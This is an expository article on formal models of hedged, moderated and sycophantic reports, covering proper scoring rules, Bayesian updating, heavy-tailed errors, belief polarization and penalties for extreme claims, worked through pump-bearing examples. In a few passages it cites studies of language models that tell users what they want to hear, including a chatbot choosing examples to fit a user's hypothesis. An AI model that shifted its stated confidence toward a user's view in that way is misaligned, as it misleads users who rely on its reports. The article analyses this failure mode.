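# Hedged and moderated reports: formal models that trade accuracy against extremity

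## Beliefs, reports and scores

A hedged report is a statement of probability or opinion weaker than the speaker's own belief. A moderated report stops short of a position someone else has put forward. Weather forecasters, expert advisers, survey respondents and language models give reports of both kinds. The formal study of such reports treats what an agent says and what it believes as separate quantities, and the rewards for a report can make the two differ. Meteorologists worked on the problem first, because they wanted to grade probability forecasts without tempting forecasters to report something other than their beliefs. Economists later used the same mathematics to elicit people's beliefs, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

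Every model of hedged and moderated reports uses four quantities. The *prior*, m, is the agent's probability for a claim before anyone presents evidence or takes a position. The *input*, u, is the probability that the person presenting the evidence asserts. The *honest belief*, b, is the agent's probability after weighing the evidence, before any incentive affects what it says. The *report* or reply, r, is what the agent then states.

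A forecaster's report r can differ from his belief b for several reasons. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau (1950) worried that a forecaster who knows how he will be graded may choose his forecasts to suit the grading system. Payment can have a similar effect even when the grading has no flaw. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who believes 0.75 but reports 0.5 because the payment for 0.5 is the same whatever happens. The desire for approval can also change a report. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the ratings that developers use to train AI assistants and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. A report that differs from the forecaster's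 belief can still be accurate on a given day, so Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, treated a forecast's match with the forecaster's judgment and its match with the weather as separate kinds of goodness.

It is less obvious what b refers to with a language model. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use "belief" for the probability a model gives when asked, and make no claim about its internal states. They ask a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its final probability. They then calculate what the final probability should have been, given the other answers. This tests only whether the answers are coherent, so a model with a foolish prior can pass. Under this definition, a model's "belief" is always a report too, but one given under conditions that distort it less.

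### From prior to honest belief

In Case A, an engineer thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a pump has a worn bearing. A technician brings a vibration reading that 60% of worn bearings and 10% of sound ones produce, and says she is 95% sure the bearing is worn. The prior is 0.30 and the input is 0.95. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 60/10, or 6.

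Bayes' rule gives the honest belief. The probability of a worn bearing with this reading is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the probability of a sound bearing with this reading is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Since the reading has occurred, only these two possibilities remain, so the probability that the bearing is worn is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72.

The same calculation is easier in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. Write Bayes' rule once for the claim and once for its negation, divide the first by the second, and the total probability of the evidence cancels. With L for the likelihood ratio, what remains is

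b/(1 − b) = L × m/(1 − m).

In Case A the prior odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 6 gives 18 to 7, which is again 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(b/(1 − b)) = log(m/(1 − m)) + log L.

The *log-odds* of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at one half, negative below and positive above, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. A given piece of evidence moves an agent the same distance on this scale wherever the agent starts, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises a probability of 0.30 by 42 percentage points, to 0.72, but raises 0.80 by only 16, to 0.96.

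Case B is a second, older pump, with a prior of 0.80 that the bearing is worn. This time the reading is only twice as likely from a worn bearing as from a sound one, and the technician again reports 0.95. The reading raises the odds from 4 to 8, so the honest belief is 8/9, or 0.889.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior m (log-odds) | 0.30 (−0.85) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| Likelihood ratio L (its log) | 6 (1.79) | 2 (0.69) |
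| Honest belief b (log-odds) | 0.72 (0.94) | 0.889 (2.08) |
| Input u (log-odds) | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.95 (2.94) |

The engineer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 44 in Case A, and 4.75 in Case B, to reach the technician's figure honestly.

In Cases A and B, the technician's confidence adds no evidence beyond the reading, because the reading is all she has to go on. The ratios of 6 and 2 already include everything her assertion is worth, so counting her confidence separately would count the reading twice. Atwell and colleagues insist that, in general, a rational agent treats a user's opinion as evidence, and if the technician had opened the pump and looked, her word would have its own likelihood ratio. But log-odds add only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works through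 a case where they are not, in which a chatbot picks examples to fit the hypothesis its user has mentioned, and the user takes them for an unbiased sample and becomes more confident in the hypothesis.

### Scoring a report

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each combination of a report and an outcome. Some writers treat the number as a reward and others as a penalty. The formulas below are penalties, as in Waghmare and Ziegel, so lower is better. Let x be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The *Brier score*, or quadratic score, is (r − x)². The *log score* is −log r if the claim is true and −log(1 − r) if it is false.

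An agent with honest belief b expects the claim to be true with probability b. If it reports r, its expected Brier loss is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The term b(1 − b) depends only on the belief, so no choice of report can reduce it. The other term is zero when r = b and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only one that minimizes the expected loss. In Case A, the engineer expects to lose 0.2016 by reporting 0.72, 0.2160 by reporting 0.60, and 0.2545 by repeating the technician's 0.95.

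Brier's example fits the formula. He took ten occasions, on three of which it rained, and calculated the score for forecasting the same probability of rain every time. A constant 0.3 scores 0.42 and a constant 0.2 scores 0.44. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so in the form used here the scores are 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, and 0.22, which is 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.2 − 0.3)².

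A rule under which the honest report gives the best expected score is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log score is also strictly proper, but its price for dishonesty has a different shape. The extra expected loss from reporting r while believing b is

b log(b/r) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − r)),

which is the *KL divergence* of the report from the belief, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the Brier score only the size of the error matters: for the engineer in Case A, 0.49 and 0.95 are equally costly, since each is 0.23 away from 0.72. Under the log score, with natural logarithms, 0.49 costs an extra 0.11 and 0.95 an extra 0.28. Overclaiming is more than twice as expensive there as underclaiming by the same amount, and a report of 1 for a claim that proves false incurs an infinite loss.

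The linear score, |r − x|, is not proper, although it looks like a natural measure of error. Its expected value in Case A is 0.72 − 0.44r, which is lowest at r = 1, so an engineer graded this way should report certainty. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out more generally that under the linear score anyone whose belief is above one half does best to report 1, and anyone whose belief is below one half does best to report 0.

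In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, when scores are treated as rewards rather than losses, every strictly proper rule with finite rewards comes from a strictly convex curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1. Every such curve also gives a strictly proper rule. The agent's reward depends on the tangent to the curve at the reported probability, and equals the tangent's height at 1 if the claim proves true and its height at 0 if it proves false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper rules. The agent's expected reward is the tangent's height at its true belief, and the tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the agent does best by reporting that belief. For the Brier score, the gap between the curve and the tangent at the true belief is (r − b)². Savage deliberately left out the log score because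 of its infinite values, according to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) includes it.

Propriety is fragile, though, because the gap (r − b)² is flat near the honest report. A small step away from honesty adds almost nothing to the expected loss. An engineer who believes 0.72 and says 0.77 adds 0.0025 to an expected loss of 0.2016. Any other incentive, however slight, will therefore shift the report at least a little if its benefit grows steadily as the report moves away from the honest one. The grading itself sometimes creates such an incentive. Forecasting offices often convert the Brier score into a "skill score" by dividing it by the score of a baseline forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that if the baseline is estimated from the same sample of events, the skill score is proper only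 in the limit of a very large sample. A penalty for extreme claims, deliberately added to a proper score, has a larger effect of the same kind.

### Hedging, moderation and sycophancy

A report's extremity is its distance from an *anchor*, which is often one half but can also be a base rate or the agent's prior. With the anchor at one half, Case A separates four things that are easy to confuse.

- *Honest uncertainty*: the engineer believes 0.72 and says 0.72, short of certainty because the reading supports no more.
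- *Hedging*: the engineer believes 0.72 and says 0.60, or says something vaguer, or declines to answer.
- *Moderation*: the engineer gives any reply nearer to one half than the technician's 0.95, whatever the cause, so 0.72 and 0.60 both qualify.
- *Sycophancy*: the engineer says 0.85, which is further toward the technician's 0.95 than her reading can justify.

The last reply, 0.85, is also moderate. It sounds cautious next to 0.95, and someone who heard only those two numbers might praise the engineer's independence. To classify a reply, one has to know b, or at least have a good estimate of it. A reply of 0.60 that is a hedge from one engineer would be an honest report from another who started at 0.20 and updated on the same reading. Similarly, 0.85 is sycophantic in Case A but would be a hedge in Case B, where the honest belief is 0.889.

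The literature does not use these words uniformly. In meteorology, hedging has long meant any difference between judgment and forecast, in either direction. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert give the example of a forecaster who believes 50% but issues 20%, a bolder claim than the belief behind it. By that standard, the sycophantic 0.85 is also a hedge, and so is a report pushed to certainty under the linear score. Wilson and Ebert also record the everyday sense of hedging, which is avoiding commitment to a single outcome. That sense is also too broad, because it would count the engineer's honest 0.72 as hedging. They observe that forecasts that avoid the extremes often earn better scores, but only because the forecaster is then free to say what he believes.

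"Sycophancy" also has a wider and a narrower use. Sharma and colleagues apply it to a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Their definition depends on motive and covers slanted feedback on a user's poems as well as changed answers to factual questions. They grant that how far a model should update on a user's opinion is a nuanced question. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to the definition used here. They hold that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it warrants, and that one must judge the weight by the support available at the time. By that standard, 0.85 was too high a figure to state in Case A even if the mechanics later open the pump and find a worn bearing.

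Under this definition, the excess movement can arise in the belief itself or only in the report. The engineer may be impressed by the technician's confidence and sincerely come to believe 0.85, or he may work out 0.72 and say 0.85 to please her. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it discourages the misreport in the second case. By itself, it can't prevent the excessive belief in the first case and can only penalize it with a worse score on average.

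## When an honest belief falls between the prior and the evidence

In Case A the engineer starts at 0.30, hears 0.95 from the technician, and honestly believes 0.72. He faces no penalty for a strong claim and has no wish to please her. Bayes' rule alone can produce this kind of compromise, which is easy to mistake for caution or tact. Under other assumptions, the honest belief overshoots the input, stays at the prior, or moves away from the input.

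### Weighting by precision

The simplest case concerns a quantity rather than a yes-or-no claim. Suppose the engineer wants to know the temperature x of a bearing. His prior for x is normal, with mean m = 60°C and standard deviation 6°C. The technician passes on a gauge reading of u = 80°C. The gauge's errors are also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 3°C, and are independent of x.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each temperature by the density of the error that would have produced the reading. Write σ for the standard deviation of the prior and τ for that of the error. The logarithm of the product, apart from a constant, is

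−(x − m)²/(2σ²) − (u − x)²/(2τ²).

This is a downward parabola in x, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − x)/σ² + (u − x)/τ² = 0, and solving for x gives the honest belief:

b = (1 − w)m + wu, where w = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

A source's *precision* is one divided by its variance, and the formula weights the prior mean and the reading in proportion to their precisions. Here w is 36/45, or 0.8, so the engineer should believe 76°C. With a worse gauge, whose errors have a standard deviation of 12, w falls to 0.2 and he should believe only 64°C.

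The posterior mean also minimizes expected squared error, for the same reason that the honest probability minimizes the Brier score. An engineer paid only for accuracy therefore reports 76. Relative to an anchor of 60, his report is more moderate than the gauge's reading of 80, but he is not hedging.

The weight w doesn't depend on the reading. An engineer who trusts this model gives a reading of 800°C the same weight of 0.8 and concludes that the bearing is at 652°C. Many economic models assume normal distributions, which imply the compromise even though it isn't stated as an assumption.

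### When the belief must lie in between

Chambers and Healy (2012), in *Updating toward the signal*, asked how far the compromise holds without normal distributions. An agent *updates toward the signal* if his posterior mean lies between his prior mean and the reading, whatever the reading is. Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee this, because for any prior mean, reading and posterior mean, there is a prior with that mean and a symmetric, independent error under which the reading produces that posterior mean.

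Their theorem gives sufficient conditions. The error must have mean zero and be independent of the quantity, and the densities of both the prior and the error must be symmetric and single-peaked (quasiconcave, which allows flat stretches). For a reading above the prior mean, the proof compares possibilities in pairs and shows what each condition contributes.

The belief can't fall below the prior mean, m. Two true values at equal distances above and below m are equally probable under the symmetric prior. The higher one requires a smaller error to explain the reading, and smaller errors are at least as probable as larger ones because the error distribution is single-peaked. Given the reading, the higher value in each pair is therefore at least as probable as the lower one.

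The belief can't pass the reading, as a comparison of errors of +5 and −5 shows. The error is symmetric, so the two are equally probable in advance. If the gauge read 5 too high, the true value is 5 below the reading, which is nearer to the prior mean than 5 above it. A single-peaked prior makes the nearer value at least as probable. The reading is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the engineer should correct it downward.

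If the prior has two peaks, the second argument fails. Chambers and Healy give an example in which the quantity is either −10 or 10, with equal probability, and the error is uniform between −2 and 2. The prior mean is 0. A reading of 9 rules out −10, so the quantity must be 10. The honest belief is therefore further from the prior mean than the reading is. An observer who saw only 0, 9 and 10 might accuse the agent of exaggerating.

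Exchanging the two distributions breaks the first argument. Suppose the quantity is uniform between −2 and 2 and the error is either −10 or 10. A reading of 9 can now come only from a true value of −1 and an error of +10, so a positive reading lowers the belief from 0 to −1. It also matters that the error is independent of the true value. If the quantity is uniform between −4 and 4, and the error has a range of ±1 when the true value is within 1 of zero but ±2 elsewhere, then a reading of 2 leads to a belief of 2.5. The instrument is more accurate near zero, so a reading of 2 is very unlikely to have come from there, and the true value is probably further out.

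None of these conditions is necessary for a particular pair of distributions. In another of their examples, the prior and the error each take the value 4 with probability 1/3 and −2 with probability 2/3. This distribution is neither symmetric nor single-peaked, yet the posterior mean is exactly half of every possible reading. But for the belief to lie between the prior mean and the reading for every independent, symmetric, single-peaked error, the prior must be symmetric and single-peaked. This is true even if only uniform errors are considered, because when a reading falls where the prior density rises a second time, a narrow uniform error will always put the belief past the reading.

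### Noisier evidence and smaller movements

The theorem places the belief within an interval but does not determine its position there. In the normal case, a noisier gauge leaves the engineer closer to his prior. Economists often rely on this pattern to infer noise from behaviour, supposing that people who respond weakly to a tax or a forecast perceive it imprecisely. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, worked out when this inference holds outside the normal case.

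The answer depends on what "noisier" means. Vaeth calls one error less precise than another if the ratio of its density to the other's never falls as one moves away from zero, so that its relative frequency grows with the size of the error. He keeps Chambers and Healy's conditions and adds that the prior must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. The less precise instrument then leaves the belief at least as close to the prior mean at every reading. Conversely, if one instrument is not less precise than another in this sense, some such prior and some reading will reverse the order. Multiplying all errors by a constant greater than one makes an instrument less precise for most familiar distributions, so the usual intuition holds in ordinary cases.

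It fails under another natural meaning of "noisier". In the sense named after the statistician David Blackwell, one instrument is less informative than another if its readings can be reproduced by adding independent noise to the other's. No one should prefer the blurred instrument for any purpose, but it can still move a belief further. Vaeth's example starts with errors from a Cauchy distribution, in which large errors are very frequent, and adds a uniform error between −1 and 1. For an agent with a narrow normal prior centred on zero, direct calculation shows that a reading of 1 moves the belief about 28% less with the blurred instrument than with the clean one, while a reading of 2 moves it about 8% more. A small response to one reading is therefore weak evidence that the agent perceives it poorly.

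Vaeth also shows that when many agents take separate readings of the same true value, their average belief lies between the truth and the prior mean, and is closer to the truth if they overrate their instruments. With a true temperature of 80°C and the good gauge, correct engineers average 76°C, while engineers who think the gauge's standard deviation is 1 instead of 3 average 79.5°C. But overconfidence makes the individual engineer less accurate over all the temperatures he might meet, because he follows the gauge's errors as well as its information. His mean squared error is 8.5, against 7.2 for the engineer who weights the gauge correctly.

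### Readings too extreme to believe

The engineer who concluded that a bearing was at 652°C did the arithmetic correctly, but he wrongly assumed that the gauge's errors were normally distributed. That assumption makes very large errors so improbable that he had to attribute the reading to a hot bearing, even though real gauges can break.

Suppose he allows a 1% chance that the gauge is broken, in which case it gives any figure between 0 and 500°C with equal probability, whatever the temperature. Otherwise it works as before. A reading is now evidence about both the temperature and whether the gauge works, and his belief is an average of 60°C and the working-gauge answer, weighted by the probability that the gauge works.

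| Gauge reading (°C) | Belief if the gauge always works | Belief if it may be broken |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 68.0 |
| 80 | 76 | 75.6 |
| 85 | 80 | 74.8 |
| 90 | 84 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 92 | 60.0 |

The probability that the gauge works drops from 97% at a reading of 80°C to 12% at 90°C. At 100°C the engineer's estimate is almost back to his prior, so the more extreme reading changes his belief less.

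Statisticians study this behaviour with *heavy-tailed* distributions, whose densities fall off like a power of the distance. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. In 1973 Philip Dawid established conditions on the prior and the error under which the posterior rejects an observation as it moves far enough away, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative conditions that are easier to check. A distant reading means either that the quantity is far from where the agent expected it or that the error is huge. If the error follows a Student t distribution with d degrees of freedom, doubling an already large error makes it less probable by a fixed factor of about 2 to the power d + 1. With a normal prior, the corresponding factor for the quantity's distance from its expected value grows without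 limit as that distance increases, so beyond some point a huge error is always the more probable explanation.

If the prior has the heavier tail and the error is normal, the agent instead abandons his prior for the data. Variance determines how much weight each source gets while they roughly agree, but when they conflict, as Andrade and O'Hagan explain, the weight depends on how quickly the tails fall. When several independent observations agree with one another, their tail exponents add, so five gauges that all read 100°C are harder for the agent to dismiss than one.

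Heavy tails are compatible with updating toward the signal. A t-distributed error is symmetric and single-peaked, so with a normal prior the belief always stays between the prior and the reading. As the reading rises, the belief stops rising and then falls back toward the prior. It may not return all the way. Andrade and O'Hagan show that when the unknown is a spread, such as the variability of the pump's vibration, increasingly extreme observations bring the belief to a fixed limit other than the prior. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review such proofs and warn that they don't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

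### A source that is wrong more often than chance

A heavy-tailed error can return the belief to the prior but cannot push it past the prior, away from the evidence. For the belief to move that way, the agent needs reason to think that the source points in the wrong direction, and the simplest reason is bias. If the engineer knows that the good gauge reads 15°C too high, a reading of 70°C indicates 55°C, and his belief should fall from 60°C to 56°C even though the displayed figure was above his expectation. Chambers and Healy exclude such cases by requiring errors with mean zero.

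Suppose an inspector answers yes or no when asked whether a bearing is worn, and he is right 40% of the time whether it is worn or sound. If he says it is worn, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. This is below 1, so his answer is evidence that the bearing is sound. An engineer whose prior probability of wear is 0.30 should lower it to 0.22, and one whose prior is 0.80 should lower it to 0.73. An inspector who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right. A person or a language model that knew the inspector's record and still moved toward his opinion, even slightly, would be sycophantic.

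"Right less often than chance" has to refer to the likelihood ratio, because a source's share of correct answers can mislead. Suppose only one bearing in ten is worn, and a test flags 60% of worn bearings and 30% of sound ones. A flag is right only 18% of the time, but its likelihood ratio is 2, so it should raise the engineer's probability that the bearing is worn from 0.10 to 0.18. Someone who calls every bearing sound is right nine times in ten but supplies no evidence. An agent who lacks the source's record has to infer its quality, sometimes from the same reports he is judging.

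### The same evidence, opposite movements

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two agents can see the same evidence and move apart in their beliefs without either reasoning badly. Psychologists call this divergence belief polarization, and many have treated it as plainly irrational. In the paper's first example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

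Alice and Bob disagree about a fact that connects the evidence to the question. In a second example, two doctors agree on how a test works and differ only in their priors. A patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2, and a high cholesterol result is most probable for Disease 1 with low blood sugar or Disease 2 with high blood sugar. Suppose the probability of a high result is 0.8 in those two combinations and 0.2 in the others. Doctor A gives Disease 1 a probability of 0.6 and is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. For her, a high result has a probability of 0.74 under Disease 1 and 0.26 under Disease 2, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8 and her probability of Disease 1 rises to 0.81. Doctor B gives Disease 1 a probability of 0.4 and is 90% sure that the blood sugar is high. His likelihood ratio is the inverse of hers, so his probability of Disease 1 falls to 0.19.

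If the result depended only on the disease, and not also on blood sugar, and the doctors agreed on how, they would have the same likelihood ratio and their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues classified the ways in which a hypothesis, a piece of evidence and one further variable can depend on each other. They found that opposite movements require a path by which background beliefs affect the evidence without passing through the hypothesis. This condition is the same whether two people move toward each other or apart. Anyone who accepts that they may rationally converge by moving in opposite directions must therefore accept that, with the same structure, they may rationally diverge.

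They applied the analysis to a well-known 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced. In one explanation that Jern and colleagues offer, participants expect researchers' findings to match the researchers' own beliefs, and think that most experts disagree with them. A supporter who reasons this way would expect a biased expert to produce the hostile study anyway, so the favourable study is more surprising and counts for more. The same reasoning leads an opponent to give more weight to the study that found no deterrence. The result could therefore have come from sound inference, but whether it did depends on what the participants actually assumed. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by the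 same group (Jern, Chang and Kemp), reports simulations in which polarization was relatively common among the Bayesian models considered, but these don't estimate how common it is among rational people. *Rational Irrationality* takes the more direct approach of fitting such models to experimental data on beliefs about climate change.

A standard Bayesian can never expect her own opinion to move in a particular direction. Before the test, Doctor A gives a high result a probability of 0.548. A high result would take her to 0.81 and a normal one to 0.35, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.60, where she started. *Rational Polarization* raises this point against accounts like that of Jern and colleagues, because people can often foresee which way their reading and their company will push them, and on standard assumptions such foreseeable drift is irrational whatever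 their background beliefs. The paper rejects the standard assumptions and defends the drift. The doctors' case needs no such revision, since neither could have foreseen the result, and a normal one would have made them change sides.

An agent can expect *other* people's beliefs to move. Two people who agree on how an experiment works but start from different priors each think their own prior mean is the best guess about the truth, so each expects the results to correct the other. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove more generally that, under standard ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's posterior mean closer to her prior mean.

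### Why a claimed 0.95 is not a reading

The theorem on updating toward the signal doesn't justify treating the technician's 0.95 as a noisy reading of the truth, like a gauge's reading of temperature, or regarding any figure between 0.30 and 0.95 as a reasonable compromise. The theorem requires errors that average zero for every true value, and the true value of "the bearing is worn" is either 1 or 0. If the bearing is worn, the errors average zero only if the technician says exactly 1 every time, because a stated probability can't exceed 1. If it isn't worn, the technician must likewise say exactly 0 every time, so only an infallible technician would meet the requirement.

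Even if readings can go outside the range from 0 to 1, an honest belief about a yes-or-no claim can still fall outside the range between the prior and the reading. A prior on such a claim has all its weight at 0 and 1, which is the two-peaked shape that produced the overshoot from 9 to 10. Suppose an instrument shows 1 for worn bearings and 0 for sound ones, plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3. An engineer who starts with a 0.30 probability that the bearings are worn and sees a reading of 0.70 should raise that probability to 0.80, which is above both the prior and the reading.

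A figure of 0.95 can be a true measurement if it is the share of worn bearings in a sample. Suppose the engineer wants to estimate the share worn in the whole plant, and the technician opened 20 bearings at random and found 19 worn. If the engineer's prior carries the same weight as having seen 10 bearings, 3 of them worn, his expected share becomes (3 + 19)/(10 + 20), or 0.73. This is a weighted average of the prior mean, 0.30, and the sample share, 0.95, and with a prior of this kind the result always lies between the two.

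To interpret a claim about one bearing, the engineer needs a model of the technician. The likelihood ratio is the probability that she would say "0.95" if the bearing were worn, divided by the probability that she would say it if the bearing were sound. The number 0.95 serves only as a label for what she said. Starting from his prior of 0.30, the engineer could reach very different honest beliefs depending on this ratio.

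| What the engineer assumes about the technician's 0.95 | Likelihood ratio | His honest belief |
|---|---|---|
| She says it about every pump | 1 | 0.30 |
| It rests only on the vibration reading of Case A | 6 | 0.72 |
| She weighed her evidence correctly from a prior of 0.50 | 19 | 0.89 |
| She weighed her evidence correctly from a prior of 0.30 | 44 | 0.95 |

The second row doesn't imply that she exaggerated, because an honest technician who began at 0.76 and saw the same reading would arrive at 0.95. Her higher starting point may come from experience, in which case it is useful to the engineer. If it is only a hunch, he should discard it and keep the factor of 6.

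In the last row he adopts her figure, and in some cases he may even have to go beyond it. Suppose that at the second pump, where both start at 0.80, the engineer takes the vibration reading himself and moves to 0.889. The technician hasn't seen the reading, but she has examined the oil, weighed what she found correctly and reached 0.95, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If the oil and the vibration are independent given the state of the bearing, the combined odds are 4 × 2 × 4.75, or 38 to 1, and the engineer should say 0.974 after hearing her 0.95.

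## Adding a penalty for extreme reports

After weighing the reading, the engineer in Case A believes there is a 0.72 chance that the bearing is worn. Suppose he now faces a penalty for strong claims, perhaps because his employer dislikes alarm. The penalty grows as his report moves away from an anchor, a, and a weight, λ, determines how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy. His best report is then no longer 0.72, although his belief hasn't changed. The shape of the penalty determines his best report and whether a reader can infer his belief from it.

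### A quadratic penalty

Under the Brier score, an engineer who believes b and reports r expects to lose (r − b)² more than he would by reporting honestly. If the extremity penalty is also a squared distance, he minimizes

(r − b)² + λ(r − a)².

The derivative is zero when (r − b) + λ(r − a) = 0, so his best report is

r = (b + λa)/(1 + λ).

With a belief of 0.72, an anchor of 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the report is (0.72 + 0.25)/1.5, or 0.647. The belief is 0.22 above the anchor, and the report is 0.147 above it. For any belief, the report's distance from the anchor is the belief's distance multiplied by 1/(1 + λ), which is two thirds here.

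Shifting the report raises his expected Brier loss by (r − b)², or 0.0054, from 0.2016 to 0.2070. That is a small increase for a shift of seven percentage points, and smaller penalties raise the loss even less. With λ = 0.05, the report moves by about 0.01 and the expected loss rises by about 0.0001, because the movement is roughly proportional to λ and the increase in loss to λ².

The choice of anchor matters as much as the weight. If the engineer measures extremity from his prior of 0.30, the same λ gives a report of (0.72 + 0.15)/1.5, or 0.58, with an accuracy loss of 0.0196. The penalty then discourages him from moving away from his prior, rather than from being confident, as it does when the anchor is one half. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) applies the idea of anchoring at the prior to whole reporting rules. Its weight controls how far reports may vary with the agent's information,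 and at one end of the weight's range the reports barely change whatever he learns.

An observer cannot tell which anchor the engineer uses from the size of the change in his reply. With the anchor at one half, he replies (0.30 + 0.25)/1.5, or 0.367, before he hears about the reading and 0.647 after. With the anchor at his prior, he replies 0.30 before and 0.58 after. Both changes are 0.28, two thirds of the honest change of 0.42.

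One half is a poor anchor for rare events because even a routine report that such an event is unlikely is then penalized as extreme. Suppose one bearing in a hundred fails in a given week, and the engineer thinks this one has twice the usual risk. With λ = 0.5 and the anchor at one half, he would turn a belief of 0.02 into a report of 0.18. With the anchor at the base rate of 0.01, he would report 0.017.

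### Absolute penalties and caps

Suppose the penalty is λ|r − a|, which grows at a constant rate with distance from the anchor. For a belief above the anchor, the derivative of (r − b)² + λ(r − a) is zero at r = b − λ/2. This penalty shifts reports toward the anchor by a fixed distance rather than a fixed proportion. With λ = 0.2 and the anchor at one half, the engineer reports 0.62, and someone who believes 0.95 reports 0.85.

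The penalty can't push a report past the anchor, because it would rise again on the other side. Any belief within λ/2 of the anchor therefore produces a report exactly at the anchor. With λ = 0.5, this happens in Case A. The first step from 0.50 toward 0.72 reduces the engineer's expected Brier loss at a rate of 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so he stays at 0.50. Anyone with a belief between 0.25 and 0.75 does the same, and someone who is certain reports only 0.75. Under a quadratic penalty, the first step adds almost nothing to the penalty, so any agent whose belief differs from the anchor moves their report at least slightly toward that belief.

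A hard cap merges strong beliefs and leaves moderate ones unchanged, whereas the absolute penalty merges moderate beliefs and keeps strong ones distinct. Suppose the employer forbids reports above 0.65 or below 0.35 and otherwise rewards accuracy alone. The expected Brier loss rises with distance from the belief, so the engineer's best choice is the nearest report allowed. That is 0.65 in Case A. An engineer who believed 0.60 would report 0.60, but beliefs of 0.72 and 0.99 would both lead to a report of 0.65.

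### Two kinds of average

Under the log score, the expected loss of accuracy is the KL divergence KL(b‖r), where the belief b comes first because the average uses its probabilities. Swapping the arguments changes the value, so with natural logarithms KL(0.99‖0.5) is 0.64 and KL(0.5‖0.99) is 1.61. A penalty based on KL divergence can therefore take two forms, which lead to different reports.

Suppose first that the engineer minimizes KL(b‖r) + λKL(a‖r). The terms that involve r are

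−(b + λa) log r − (1 − b + λ(1 − a)) log(1 − r).

This is 1 + λ times the expected log loss of an agent whose belief is (b + λa)/(1 + λ). Because the log score is proper, that agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting this belief, so the engineer's best report is also (b + λa)/(1 + λ). This is a weighted arithmetic mean of the engineer's belief and the anchor, and it equals the best report under the quadratic penalty, which is 0.647 in Case A.

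Now put the report first in both terms and minimize KL(r‖b) + λKL(r‖a). The derivative of KL(r‖b) with respect to r is the log-odds of r minus the log-odds of b, so the best report satisfies

log-odds(r) = (log-odds(b) + λ log-odds(a))/(1 + λ).

This is called a geometric mixture because averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of odds. An anchor of one half has log-odds of zero, so the penalty divides the log-odds of the belief by 1 + λ. In Case A, the log-odds fall from 0.94 to 0.63 and the report is 0.652. If the anchor is the prior, the engineer in effect discounts the evidence by treating a likelihood ratio of 6 as 6 to the power 2/3, or 3.3, and reports 0.586.

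Both mixtures are familiar from work on pooling, which combines several experts' probabilities into one. The engineer's report pools two experts, one who shares his belief and one who always states the anchor. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) shows that minimizing the average squared distance to the experts gives an arithmetic mean, while minimizing the average KL divergence gives an arithmetic or a geometric mean, depending on the direction of the divergence. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) calls the two KL results classical. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) considers this sensitivity to direction a drawback of the log score. The Brier score avoids it because its divergence, (r − b)², is the same in either order.

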